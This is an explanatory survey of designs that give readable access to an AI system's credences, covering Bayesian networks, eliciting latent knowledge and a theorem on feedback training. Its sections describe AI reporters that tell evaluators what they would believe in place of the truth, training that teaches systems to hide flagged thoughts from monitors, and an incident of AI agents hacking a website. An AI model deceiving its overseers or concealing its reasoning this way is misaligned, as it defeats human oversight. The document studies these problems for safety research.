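# Architectures that guarantee readable access to an AI system's beliefs and credences

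## What guaranteed access to a system's credences would mean

Some designs for AI systems store the system's beliefs about the world in a component that people can query directly. An engineer can enter a statement, such as "this valve will fail within a month", and get back the probability that the system itself uses. Most AI systems in use today don't provide this access. Their developers train a neural network, a mass of numerical weights that an algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit the training data, and whatever the network learns about the world is spread across those weights. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians new to the subject, calls such systems illegible because even the engineers who design them often cannot follow their reasoning, except by reading the text the systems produce while working through a problem.

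### The vocabulary, with a car that will not start

A *credence* is the probability that a person or system assigns to a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A driver who thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that her car's battery is flat has a credence of 0.1 in the statement "the battery is flat". In writing about AI systems, a *belief* is a statement with a credence attached, and using the word does not imply that the system is conscious. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define a belief as a probabilistic statement derived from the system's internal model. Their example is a system that is 80% confident that a certain decision will lead to a certain event.

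The driver's *world model* is what she knows about how cars are and how they change: flat batteries stop engines from starting and make headlights dim, and jump leads from a neighbour's car get round the problem. The battery's charge is a *latent variable*, a quantity she cannot see and has to infer. *Inference* is the computation that leads from the model and the evidence to an answer. Suppose that with a flat battery the engine fails to start 9 times in 10, and that with a healthy one it fails, through some other fault, 1 time in 20. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on evidence, combines these figures with her starting credence, the *prior*:

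$$P(\text{flat}\mid\text{no start})=\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.05\times 0.9}\approx 0.67$$

The vertical bar reads "given". The result, about 0.67, is the *posterior*, her credence once she has taken the silent engine into account.

A *query* is a request for a credence, often under a condition. The condition can be an observation or an action, and the right credence can depend on which it is. If a driver notices that her headlights are dim, her credence that the battery is flat should rise. That credence should not change if she dims them herself, even though the lights look the same. Researchers on causality mark the deliberate case with a "do", as in P(flat | do(dim the lights)). Queries about a plan need this form because they concern what would follow from an action, not what observing the action would suggest.

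What the driver does next depends on something that the world model leaves out. The *planner* is the part of a system that chooses actions, and it needs a ranking of outcomes as well as credences: a driver in a hurry rings for a taxi, while one with the same credences and a free morning fetches the jump leads. Levine separates the pieces in the same way. The world model consists of a rule p, for which states of the world produce which observations, and a rule T, for how states change under the system's actions. A separate utility function scores the outcomes. The system's credence q<sub>t</sub>(z) that the world is in hidden state z then moves in two steps at each moment t:

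$$\bar q_t(z)=\sum_{z'}T(z\mid z',a_{t-1})\,q_{t-1}(z'),\qquad q_t(z)\propto p(x_t\mid z)\,\bar q_t(z)$$

The system first adjusts its old credences for the expected effect of its last action a<sub>t−1</sub>. It then reweights them by how well each state predicts the new observation x<sub>t</sub>. The driver does this when she leaves the leads connected for ten minutes, expects more charge in the battery, and tries the key again. An exact update requires summing over every possible state of the world, so large systems approximate it.

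### Beliefs guessed from behaviour

Observing a system's behaviour may not be enough to work out its credences. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments and whose expectations about both exactly match reality for the patients it has treated so far. The system then moves to patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure, which also affects the outcome, at a fixed level. Two internal models can agree on every observation of the old patients but lead to opposite choices for the new ones. In one model, treatment A works for 1 in 5 of the new patients and treatment B for 4 in 5. In the other, A works for 4 in 5 and B for 2 in 5. Nobody can tell which model the system uses by watching it treat the old patients. The paper also proves that nobody can determine from behaviour alone how much harm a system believes its decisions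 cause.

Levine recounts a theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent that keeps choosing almost optimally while experimenters change its environment in many different ways. If the experimenters know what the agent is scored on, they can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from the points at which its choices switch. But safety researchers are often unsure of an agent's goal, and without that knowledge, many combinations of goal and causal model fit the same behaviour. The theorem also does not establish whether or how the agent represents the causal model internally.

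### A specification in four parts

Guaranteed access replaces guessing with an interface that takes a statement s and, if needed, a condition c, and returns a number C(s | c) between 0 and 1. Having such an interface proves little, since a program that answers 0.5 to everything has one too. The guarantee therefore has four parts, any three of which can hold without the fourth: coverage, readability, coherence and faithfulness.

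*Coverage* is the range of statements for which the answer is meaningful. A simple spam filter computes the probability that a message is junk. Anyone can read that number, it obeys the laws of probability, and the filter uses it to sort the mail. But the filter has no credence about whether the message will cost its recipient money. A guarantee has to specify its range, which for safety must include the harms that people care about. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper on systems with quantitative safety guarantees, similarly calls for a world model that is fine-grained enough to express the safety requirements but need not be complete.

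A bank's fraud detector might have ten thousand internal variables, which a learning algorithm invented and numbered. It reports a credence of 0.83 for variable 4071, consistent with all its other reports, and freezes accounts based on that credence, but nobody knows what the variable stands for. The detector lacks *readability*, which requires that people understand the terms of a statement as the system uses them and can trace the credence back to the stored material that produced it. An English label on the variable would not be enough if there were an ontology mismatch, meaning that the system models the world using different concepts from the ones people use to ask about it.

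Credences have *coherence* when they agree with one another under the laws of probability. The credences in a statement and its negation must sum to 1, and the credence in "it will rain and the roof will leak" can't be higher than the credence in "it will rain". A route planner for lorries might look up English sentences in a large store that several contractors filled independently, and find 0.7 for "the bridge will hold" and 0.6 for "the bridge will not hold". Both sentences are plain and the store covers nearly every road and load, but the planner acts on whichever entry it finds first. An inspector who checks one wording may be reassured even though the planner used the other to choose the route. Betting at these credences would also guarantee a loss. Someone who pays 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the bridge holds, and 60p for one worth £1 if it does not, spends £1.30 and gets back £1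 either way.

*Faithfulness* means that the credences people read are the ones that drive the system's behaviour. A warehouse robot might have a broad, well-labelled and consistent probabilistic model of the warehouse that only feeds a screen in the manager's office, while a separate neural network steers. Removing the model would not change how the robot drives. Experimenters can look for this fault by changing a stored credence and checking whether the system's actions change.

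The four parts do not ensure that the credences are correct, or even *calibrated*. Credences are calibrated when, for example, about 80% of the statements given 0.8 turn out true. Levine gives the example of a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery point, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The drone's false belief could still be covered, readable, coherent and faithful.

### Why this is weaker than alignment, and what it would buy

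Guaranteed access to a system's credences changes what people can know about the system, but it doesn't make the system aligned, which would require its goals to fit what people want. Levine points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. If the drone carrying the bomb had a belief store that met the whole specification, an inspector who asked for the probability that someone will die if the flight goes ahead might read 0.95. The drone would have reported its credence properly, and its goal would still be to deliver the bomb.

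Access is a "weaker" requirement than alignment in the sense that designers do not first have to write down human values or train them into the system. Alignment does not guarantee access, however, because a system could pursue exactly the right goals and still be opaque.

Guaranteed access to a system's credences would most directly allow a check on its plans. Before an action goes ahead, a supervising program could read the system's credence that the action would lead to a listed harm, and block the action if that credence is too high. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build their proposal around such a check in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their guardrail withholds an output if releasing it, rather than abstaining, would raise the probability of harm by more than a set limit.

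The pizza drone would pass the same check, because it expects no harm. Access can still help if someone who knows the street thinks to ask for the probability that the delivery point is a road, because they can then find the error before take-off. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from lack of data, as well as deliberate misuse, from their safety argument. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that even accurate prediction does not establish safety, since errors can also enter through memory, the evaluation of plans, or their execution.

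A harder objection comes from *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence. They grant that reading a system's thoughts would help, but they expect that developers who caught a dangerous thought would retrain the system until it stopped setting off the alarm. This would teach the system to hide the thought and leave the underlying preference in place. Their objection applies to networks that developers grow first and inspect afterwards. They allow that alarms might help researchers find and repair flaws in systems built on a mature theory of intelligence. A readable design is still partly exposed to the problem, because training that penalises a high credence in harm acts on the stored credences themselves, and the guarantee of access would have to hold under that training.

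### Where the assurance could come from

A claim that a system meets the specification can be based on its architecture, its training objective, or tests on the trained network.

Architectural assurance comes from how a system's parts connect. If the planner gets information about the world only from the belief store, someone can confirm this by reading the code before the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each approach would provide if it worked. At level 1, the world model is a trained black-box simulator that answers queries about what would happen but that nobody can audit. At level 3, it consists of probabilistic causal models that human experts have all audited, even where machine learning helped generate them. Level 4 requires formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. Dalrymple and colleagues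 concede that people may be too complicated for any model of them to be both interpretable and highly accurate.

In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the reason to trust the system's probabilities comes from the training objective. Their Predictor is a neural network whose weights are no easier to read than any other network's, but it takes a statement in ordinary language, with a context, and returns a probability. They argue mathematically that the loss, the score that training drives down, reaches its minimum when the outputs equal the Bayesian posterior, and that training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers. Real training stops short of the minimum, so they also argue that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss. They acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs that it cannot put into statements, so the design only partly solves the problem of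 *eliciting latent knowledge*, getting a system to report what it knows.

Tests come last in a system's life and work on any network. Developers question the system, try to provoke bad behaviour, read its reasoning text, or fit a *probe*, a small program that predicts from the network's internal activity whether a statement is true. Levine notes that investigators of the July 2026 incident, in which AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Newer models increasingly reason without producing such text. Tests can show that a fault exists, but they put no firm limit on the faults that remain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release.

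A probe on a trained network finds a pattern that tracked the truth on the examples tested, but the network's design doesn't guarantee that later computation uses that pattern or that the pattern will hold on new inputs. With access by construction, the designers decide before training where the system stores its credences and which of its parts read them, so an observer can read the same credences the system uses.

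### From inaccessible information to inspectable models

The underlying worry takes its name from *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020), which imagines a model that predicts what Alice will say next. The model might contain a detailed representation of her thoughts and still be unable to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" Christiano thought it very plausible that AI systems would build up important knowledge that is inaccessible in this way.

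*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (Flint, 2020) argues against relying on search, the automated hunt for a program that scores well, and in favour of designing AI the way engineers design aeroplanes and microwaves. A network that predicts the planets' positions may in some sense have found Newton's laws, but nobody can read them off its weights, and rewarding it for plausible explanations would teach it to produce them whether or not they were true. Christiano replied that designed AI was performing much worse than AI produced by search, though AI systems might themselves become the designers and narrow the gap. A commenter who had worked on a hand-coded, legible learning algorithm reported that inaccessible information was still a very hard problem there, because what such a system learns from reading a book may be as opaque as any trained network. If that is right,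 a design has to make the learned contents readable as well as the learning code.

In the discussion under a later explainer, *Introduction to inaccessible information*, one commenter described a choice between training a capable AI to explain itself afterwards and building it so that people can inspect and tune its world model from the start. Another doubted that the distinction was sharp, since an AI with an added "explaining module" differs little from one designed with such a module. That objection is fair if the module only generates explanations, but not if the planner cannot act without the part that people read.

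Later proposals aim to make the contents readable. Dalrymple and colleagues asked in 2024 for a world model that people can audit or monitor while the system runs. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, goes further and proposes a world model with no agent on top, explicitly as a substitute for fully solving alignment. Ruthenis bets that the shortest description of the world in a language people already know, such as Python, will also be one they can learn to read, as they would a vast codebase. By Ruthenis's own assessment, work on one of the three subproblems has barely begun. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes agents that refine a predictive model while building a symbolic abstraction of it for formal checking. Bengio and colleagues keep the neural network and make its questions and answers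 readable, but they give only a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm, for the step that prepares its training data.

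## Why training a system to report its beliefs gives no guarantee

Developers could train an ordinary neural network to answer questions about what it believes, instead of building a readable system. They would reward correct answers to the questions they can check and hope the network also answers the others honestly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for ways this plan could fail. The problem in their title, ELK for short, is how to get a trained model to report what it has worked out about things its users cannot see.

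### A vault with a camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does. One part of the system, the predictor, is a network that takes recent footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system tries many sequences on the predictor and carries out the one whose forecast footage people would rate best.

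Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that a robber has already taken, and the predicted footage would look perfect. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on whether the owner's sensors can always keep up with the vault's planning.

The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, because otherwise it couldn't forecast the footage from a camera that no longer shows the room. Developers could therefore attach a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on cases that people fully understand, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

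### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the forecast footage to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

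As long as the human labellers are right, both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. They differ once a stronger AI finds a form of tampering that nobody would notice. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator, which copies them, and penalise the translator for correct answers.

Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which reporter training would find. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives one reason to expect something like the simulator. A policy of giving the most convincing answer has a short description because it reuses the model's existing skill at predicting people. An honest policy needs extra machinery for translation. True explanations can also be less convincing than false ones. Suppose a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today because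 he refuses it every third day. A human judge may prefer the false explanation that Bob refuses ice cream in cold weather and today is cold.

### Attempts to break the tie

The developers could look for training questions on which the two reporters disagree. In one scheme, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. If the operator exploits one of a hundred possible flaws in the camera's software, they know what happened, but an observer may not think of that flaw. This scheme defeats a reporter that copies the observer, but not one that reasons as well as possible within human concepts, since that reporter would check all hundred flaws. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

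Developers could also penalise the simulator for how it computes its answers, but a penalty on complexity can favour it over the translator, even though the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues give an example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Their predictor tracks single cells, while the people in the example see only objects made of many cells. The translator has to store the full pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the objects' size. The human rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so with large enough objects the simulator can be the simpler program.

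*Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a penalty on computing time as more promising, because the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy enough for the human simulator to answer with little computation. *ELK prize results*, also from the Alignment Research Center, describes a further obstacle for some later proposals, which used extra tasks that involved predicting people to tell the reporters apart. A scrambled human simulator could do badly on those tasks and still answer questions by simulating a person.

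These counterexamples are hypothetical and do not show that networks trained today become human simulators. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely that case is. Christiano put the chance that any strategy could meet this standard at perhaps 50%.

### Honesty and truthfulness in a causal diagram

In June 2026, researchers formalized the argument as a theorem. They state it using *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect three kinds of variable: chance variables, which are determined by the environment; decisions, which an agent makes; and utilities, which score the result.

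One example is a system that reports the weather on a mountain pass. The weather Y is a chance variable that affects the pressure and humidity readings the system receives. The system's answer D is a decision that can depend only on the question and the readings. The utility U is the answer's score. Variables are observable if the developers can see them and latent otherwise. If the developers have nobody on the pass, Y is latent, and they can't compute a training score directly from it.

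The theory uses two versions of the diagram. One records how the environment really works, and the other records how the system takes it to work. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the real weather. It is *honest* if it names the value that the system itself considers most probable:

$$P_A(Y=y\mid \text{readings})\ \ge\ P_A(Y=\hat y\mid \text{readings})\quad\text{for every alternative } \hat y$$

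Here P<sub>A</sub> is the probability in the system's own version. If a system has credences of 0.6 in sunshine, 0.2 in rain and 0.2 in fog, its report of sunshine is honest even if it is raining. A football referee is also honest but not truthful if he overrules his accurate linesmen because he wrongly thinks they have taken bribes.

Honesty under this definition provides less information than readable credences would. The weather system may report "sunshine" whether its credence is 0.6 or 0.99, and both answers are honest, although someone planning to cross the pass would want to know the difference.

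### When correct feedback does reward honesty

Suppose an infallible evaluator gives the system a reward of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. The system's expected reward for an answer then equals its credence in that answer. In the example, the expected reward is 0.6 for "sunshine" and 0.2 for each of the other two answers, so the honest answer has the highest expected reward.

For a capable enough system, honest answers are also true. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of environments if it acts optimally in each of them, for instance in a wet season, in a dry one, and with a faulty barometer. The proof builds on the theorem by Richens and Everitt, which links near-optimal choices across many changed environments to an accurate causal model. Let δ be the most reward that the agent loses, in any environment, compared with the best possible policy. If the readings are enough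 to settle what the weather is, the agent's credence in the true weather y* satisfies

$$P_A(Y=y^*\mid \text{readings})\ \ge\ 1-k\delta$$

for some constant k that depends on the environment. Once kδ falls below one half, the true answer is more probable for the agent than all the others together, so its best guess is right. The result holds for almost all environments in which the best action depends on circumstances and the agent's answer affects nothing except its score. A forecast that closes the pass, and so changes where people are, could break that last condition if the score depended on where they went.

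Real evaluators make mistakes, and training can reward dishonesty if the system can predict them. Suppose the system's credence in a storm is 0.9 and its credence in sunshine is 0.1, and the evaluator misjudges the weather at random on 1 day in 10. The probability that the evaluator will judge "storm" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the honest answer still gets the highest expected reward. But suppose the evaluator relies on a webcam that freezes in the cold and keeps showing an old picture of blue sky. A system that can tell from its readings when this happens gets more reward by answering "sunshine" during the storm. If the training data contain predictable mistakes of this kind, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Such an agent is an *evaluation simulator*, the general form of the human simulator, and gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe.

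Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the probabilities it holds. Calculating the score requires the true outcome, so developers can't apply the rule to something they never observe. The rule also relies on the forecaster trying to maximise its score at the time, but an AI system in use has to answer honestly when nobody is scoring it.

### The impossibility theorem

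The main theorem holds even if the evaluator is right about every training case. For example, the webcam might work throughout training and freeze only in a later winter.

| Situation | Weather | Evaluator's judgement | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, webcam working | Sunshine | Sunshine | "Sunshine", reward 1 | "Sunshine", reward 1 |
| Training, webcam working | Storm | Storm | "Storm", reward 1 | "Storm", reward 1 |
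| Later, webcam frozen | Storm | Sunshine | "Storm", reward 0 | "Sunshine", reward 1 |

The proof compares two goals the system could learn: giving the answer that the evidence makes most probable, and matching the evaluator's answer. If the evaluator is never wrong in training, the same policies are optimal for both goals in every training environment. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training, and nothing in its performance would lead the training algorithm to alter it. In the first environment where the evaluator errs, the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

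The theorem assumes that the training score follows the evaluator's best guess, and that this guess is always right in training but wrong in at least one other environment. It also assumes that the training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable in training: for all the developers know, the algorithm could return any of them. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. So no feedback-based strategy of this kind, which depends only on the agent's behaviour, is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not need the restrictions on the earlier results, such as the requirement that answers have no side effects.

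The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Networks might naturally tend to learn honest reporting, and the theorem would not apply to developers who knew this. But developers could not learn it from training scores, because the honest agent and the simulator get the same scores. The theorem also doesn't give the probability that training will produce a simulator, so it is compatible with training nearly always producing honest systems.

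The theorem covers only best guesses about single variables. A similar problem seems likely for credences, since a system could learn to report the evaluator's credence instead of its own, but that would need a separate proof. The theory also assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so it does not address ontology mismatch.

In the theorem, an agent is any function that assigns a way of answering to each environment. It doesn't need to have plans, so the results also apply to non-agentic predictors, which only answer questions. Bengio and colleagues, whose Predictor is meant to have no goals, treat ELK as a basic challenge to any safety case built on honesty. They respond by giving factual claims a different syntax from things that people say.

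### What remains possible

Some developers may accept honesty that is likely but not certain. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that shows a language model many levels of oversight during training, whereas ordinary training fits it to one standard. When using the model, developers ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. They hope the model has learned how answers change as oversight improves and can extend the pattern. If no ideal evaluator labelled the training data, the developers cannot directly check whether the model has extended it correctly.

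The theorem covers only scores computed from variables that developers can observe, so it does not apply to training signals that use a network's internal activity. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that information beyond behaviour seems necessary. But their penalties on complexity and computing time use such information and failed, so a method outside the theorem's scope can still produce a human simulator.

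Constraining the architecture is another way to avoid the tie. In the SmartVault, the reporter is an extra component that must learn to read the predictor, and its training cannot ensure that it does this rather than imitate a person. If the designers instead build a system whose planner takes its credences from a store that people can also query, they do not need to train a reporter on easy questions and trust it on hard ones. The store must still cover the things people ask about, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

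## Probabilistic models with named variables

The oldest way to build a belief store that people can query is to write down a *joint probability distribution* over variables that the designers have named. Such a distribution assigns a probability to every combination of the variables' values. Take a pipe in a chemical plant and an alarm that should sound if the pipe leaks. The pipe has a leak with probability 0.01. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is a leak and 0.05 if there isn't. Multiplying these figures fills in the whole store:

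| | Alarm sounds | Alarm silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.0095 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| No leak | 0.0495 | 0.9405 | 0.99 |
| Total | 0.059 | 0.941 | 1 |

An engineer who hears the alarm needs only the first column:

$$P(\text{leak}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.0095}{0.059}\approx 0.16$$

The credence is only 0.16, even though the alarm catches 95% of leaks, because leaks are so rare that most alarms are false. Every answer comes from the same table, so exact answers are always coherent. Anyone who doubts the 0.16 can trace it to the three numbers used to calculate it and dispute them.

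### How a Bayesian network stores the distribution

A full table soon becomes too large to write down. With 30 yes-or-no variables it has more than a billion entries. A *Bayesian network* stores the same information in pieces. It is a diagram with one node for each variable and arrows from some variables, the *parents*, to others that depend on them directly. The arrows never form a loop. Each node has a small table of its probabilities given its parents' values, and the joint distribution is the product of these tables:

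$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \text{parents of }x_i)$$

If none of the 30 variables has more than three parents, each table needs at most eight numbers and the whole network at most 240. According to *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, the size of a network's specification in many cases grows in proportion to the number of variables, while the size of a full table grows exponentially.

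Suppose the plant also has an operator who phones the supervisor with probability 0.9 if the alarm sounds and 0.01 if it doesn't. The network is then leak → alarm → call. A supervisor at home gets a call and asks for the credence in a leak. She doesn't know whether the alarm sounded, so the inference program has to *sum out* that variable by adding up the cases in which it did and didn't:

$$P(\text{leak},\text{call})=0.01\times(0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.01)\approx 0.0086$$

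$$P(\text{no leak},\text{call})=0.99\times(0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.01)\approx 0.0540$$

Dividing the first figure by the sum of the two gives about 0.14. This is a little less than the 0.16 for someone who hears the alarm directly, because the operator sometimes calls about other things.

The missing arrows carry information too. This network has no arrow from the leak to the call, which means the operator learns of leaks only through the alarm. If he can also smell the chemical, the network is wrong, and a colleague who knows the plant could spot the mistake in the diagram.

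When the arrows follow cause and effect, the program can also use the network to predict the effects of actions. If someone presses the alarm's test button, the program cuts the arrow from leak to alarm before it computes the credence in a leak. That credence stays at 0.01 because pressing the button isn't evidence of a leak.

A model of this kind has a credence for any combination of its named variables, such as a leak with a silent alarm, but for nothing else. The plant's network has no credence about sabotage unless an engineer added a variable for it.

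People may have little reason to trust a network's numbers, even when it covers the right questions and they can read it. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) considers networks for arms-control inspections, in which a device measures an object and shows inspectors a green or red light. Experts such as diplomats may be able to understand the diagram, but data for learning the arrows and probabilities are hard to find in this field, and the networks do not seem to come with a way to build confidence that they are adequate.

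### Beliefs that change over time

The pipe can start to leak at any hour, and engineers can repair it. The standard model for such cases is a *partially observed Markov decision process*. An agent acts in an environment whose state it cannot see, gets an observation after each action, and receives a reward that depends on the state and the action. The next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent's *belief state* is the set of credences q(z) it assigns to the environment's possible states z. The agent revises these credences with the update formula given earlier, first predicting the effect of its last action and then reweighting by the new observation.

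Suppose an intact pipe springs a leak with probability 0.01 each hour, and a leak continues until someone repairs it. The alarm sounds in the first hour, so the credence in a leak is 0.16. If the engineers wait, the predicted probability of a leak in the second hour is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.01, or about 0.17. A second alarm then raises the credence to about 0.79, while silence lowers it to about 0.01. If the engineers instead attempt a repair that stops a leak 9 times in 10, the predicted probability falls to about 0.02, and a second alarm raises it only to about 0.32. The alarms are the same in both cases, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.32 comes from the attempted repair.

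This calculation treats the two alarms as separate pieces of evidence. If a stuck sensor can cause false alarms hour after hour, the second alarm adds much less evidence, and the state needs another variable for the sensor's condition.

### Why the belief state is enough for the planner

An optimal planner can throw away its records of past actions and observations and keep only the belief state. The argument works backwards from the last decision. With one action left, the expected reward of action a is the sum over states z of q(z)r(z, a), where q(z) is the probability the belief state assigns to z and r is the reward. This sum depends on the past only through q, so two histories that lead to the same belief state have the same best final action.

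With more steps to go, the planner also has to consider what it will observe next and what it will then believe. The probability of each observation x depends only on the current belief state and the action, and the update formula yields the next belief state, written q<sup>a,x</sup>, from q, a and x. The best achievable total reward with k steps left is therefore

$$V_k(q)=\max_a\Big[\sum_z q(z)\,r(z,a)+\sum_x P(x\mid q,a)\,V_{k-1}(q^{a,x})\Big]$$

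If the value with k − 1 steps left depends only on the belief state, so does the value with k steps left. By induction, the value depends only on the belief state for a plan of any length. An engineer taking over a shift could therefore plan equally well without the logbook if she inherited the exact belief state and the model was correct.

Because of this result, designers can, in principle, guarantee access by giving the planner only the store that people read, and not the raw sensor data, without making it perform worse. But the planner needs the joint distribution, and a screen that lists a credence for each variable doesn't show all of it. Suppose two pipes each have a credence of 0.5 for a leak. The chance that both are leaking is zero if exactly one is, but 0.25 if the leaks are independent. If the plant can survive one leak but not two, the planner should act differently in the two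 cases, although the screen shows the same list.

The planner also doesn't need a belief state that people can read. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study world models for testing AI agents in simulation. They prove that the complete history of actions and outcomes can always serve as the state of a world model, but smaller models can produce the same behaviour. Some of the most compact use *quasi-probabilities*, which fit into the same calculations as probabilities but can be negative. Rosas and colleagues find that this compression makes the models less interpretable. A designer with limited computer memory therefore has a reason to replace readable credences with numbers that have no plain meaning.

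### Readable models can be expensive to query

Even when every table in a Bayesian network is readable, computing an answer from it can take too long. A simple program that sums out 30 yes-or-no variables has to add up about a billion cases. Better programs push the sums inside the products, as in the calculation for the supervisor's call. They can handle a long chain of variables quickly, but networks with many interlocking paths are harder.

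Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*, so a fast method for all networks would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including large timetabling puzzles. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the network's size if the network can have any shape and the evidence can be about any variables. For some classes of network, the time grows more slowly.

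A puzzle with n on-off switches and a long list of rules, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 7 is off", illustrates the difficulty. The question is whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. A modeller can represent each switch as a fair coin, add a variable for each rule, and combine the rule variables step by step into a variable S that is true when every rule holds. If m of the 2<sup>n</sup> settings obey every rule, then P(S) = m/2<sup>n</sup>, so computing this credence exactly would also determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

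An approximate answer might seem good enough for safety purposes, since few decisions turn on the third decimal place. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a credence to a fixed accuracy is NP-hard too, a result that CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* lists beside Cooper's. The same puzzle shows how this can happen. The modeller adds one more coin, B, and then another n + 10 coins. The evidence E is true in two cases: B lands heads and S is true, or B lands tails and all n + 10 extra coins land heads. Then

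$$P(B\text{ heads}\mid E)=\frac{m}{m+2^{-10}}$$

The credence is 0 if the puzzle has no solution and above 0.999 if it has one or more. Even an estimate that could be wrong by 0.4 would be enough to determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

Both theorems concern the worst case, and many useful networks are much easier. For the others, CNRS considers simplifying the problem the only option, for example with general-purpose approximations based on heuristics and sampling.

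A sampling program for the plant might simulate 10,000 hours using the network's probabilities. The alarm would sound in about 590 of them, and about 95 of those would have a leak, giving an estimate near 0.16 with a typical error of 0.015. The method is much less accurate when the evidence is rare. If the engineers ask about a combination of readings that occurs once in a million hours, 10,000 simulated hours will probably contain no example. More refined methods concentrate on cases that fit the evidence, but none of them can avoid the theorem's limit for every network.

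*Variational* methods replace the true posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Individual credences can then be badly wrong. Suppose the evidence shows that exactly one of two pipes is leaking, with equal probability for each, and the simpler family treats the pipes as independent. Under the usual measure of closeness, the approximation must give zero probability to any combination the model rules out, here two leaks or none. The only independent distributions that meet this condition give one pipe a probability of 1 of leaking and the other a probability of 0. The program would return a credence of 1 or 0 for the first pipe, while the model implies 0.5.

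A guarantee of access therefore has to specify which number people get. The credence that the model implies may be too hard to compute exactly, and the planner acts on an approximation. If an inspector's program runs its own approximation, the inspector may read 0.02 when the planner used 0.2, even though both numbers come from the same well-labelled model. It would be safer for the planner to record the value it used. Approximate answers may also lose the coherence that a single joint distribution ensures, since separate sampler runs can return credences in a statement and its negation that do not add up to 1.

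### NET-VISA, a monitor for nuclear tests

NET-VISA is a Bayesian model with named variables that runs at global scale. It helps monitor compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty is not yet in force, but the commission preparing for it, the CTBTO, already operates a network of sensors. At the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned stations were certified, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

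The stations record waves in rock, water and air. Software at a data centre in Vienna picks out *arrivals*, the moments when a wave seems to reach a station, then has to work out which arrivals came from the same earthquake or explosion and which are noise. Since 2001 a program called Global Association has done this by trying combinations of arrivals for each cell of a global grid. It settles conflicts between these combinations using many parameters that are hard to tune. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) explains that the resulting automatic lists matter because they are the first of the centre's products that would point to a suspicious explosion.

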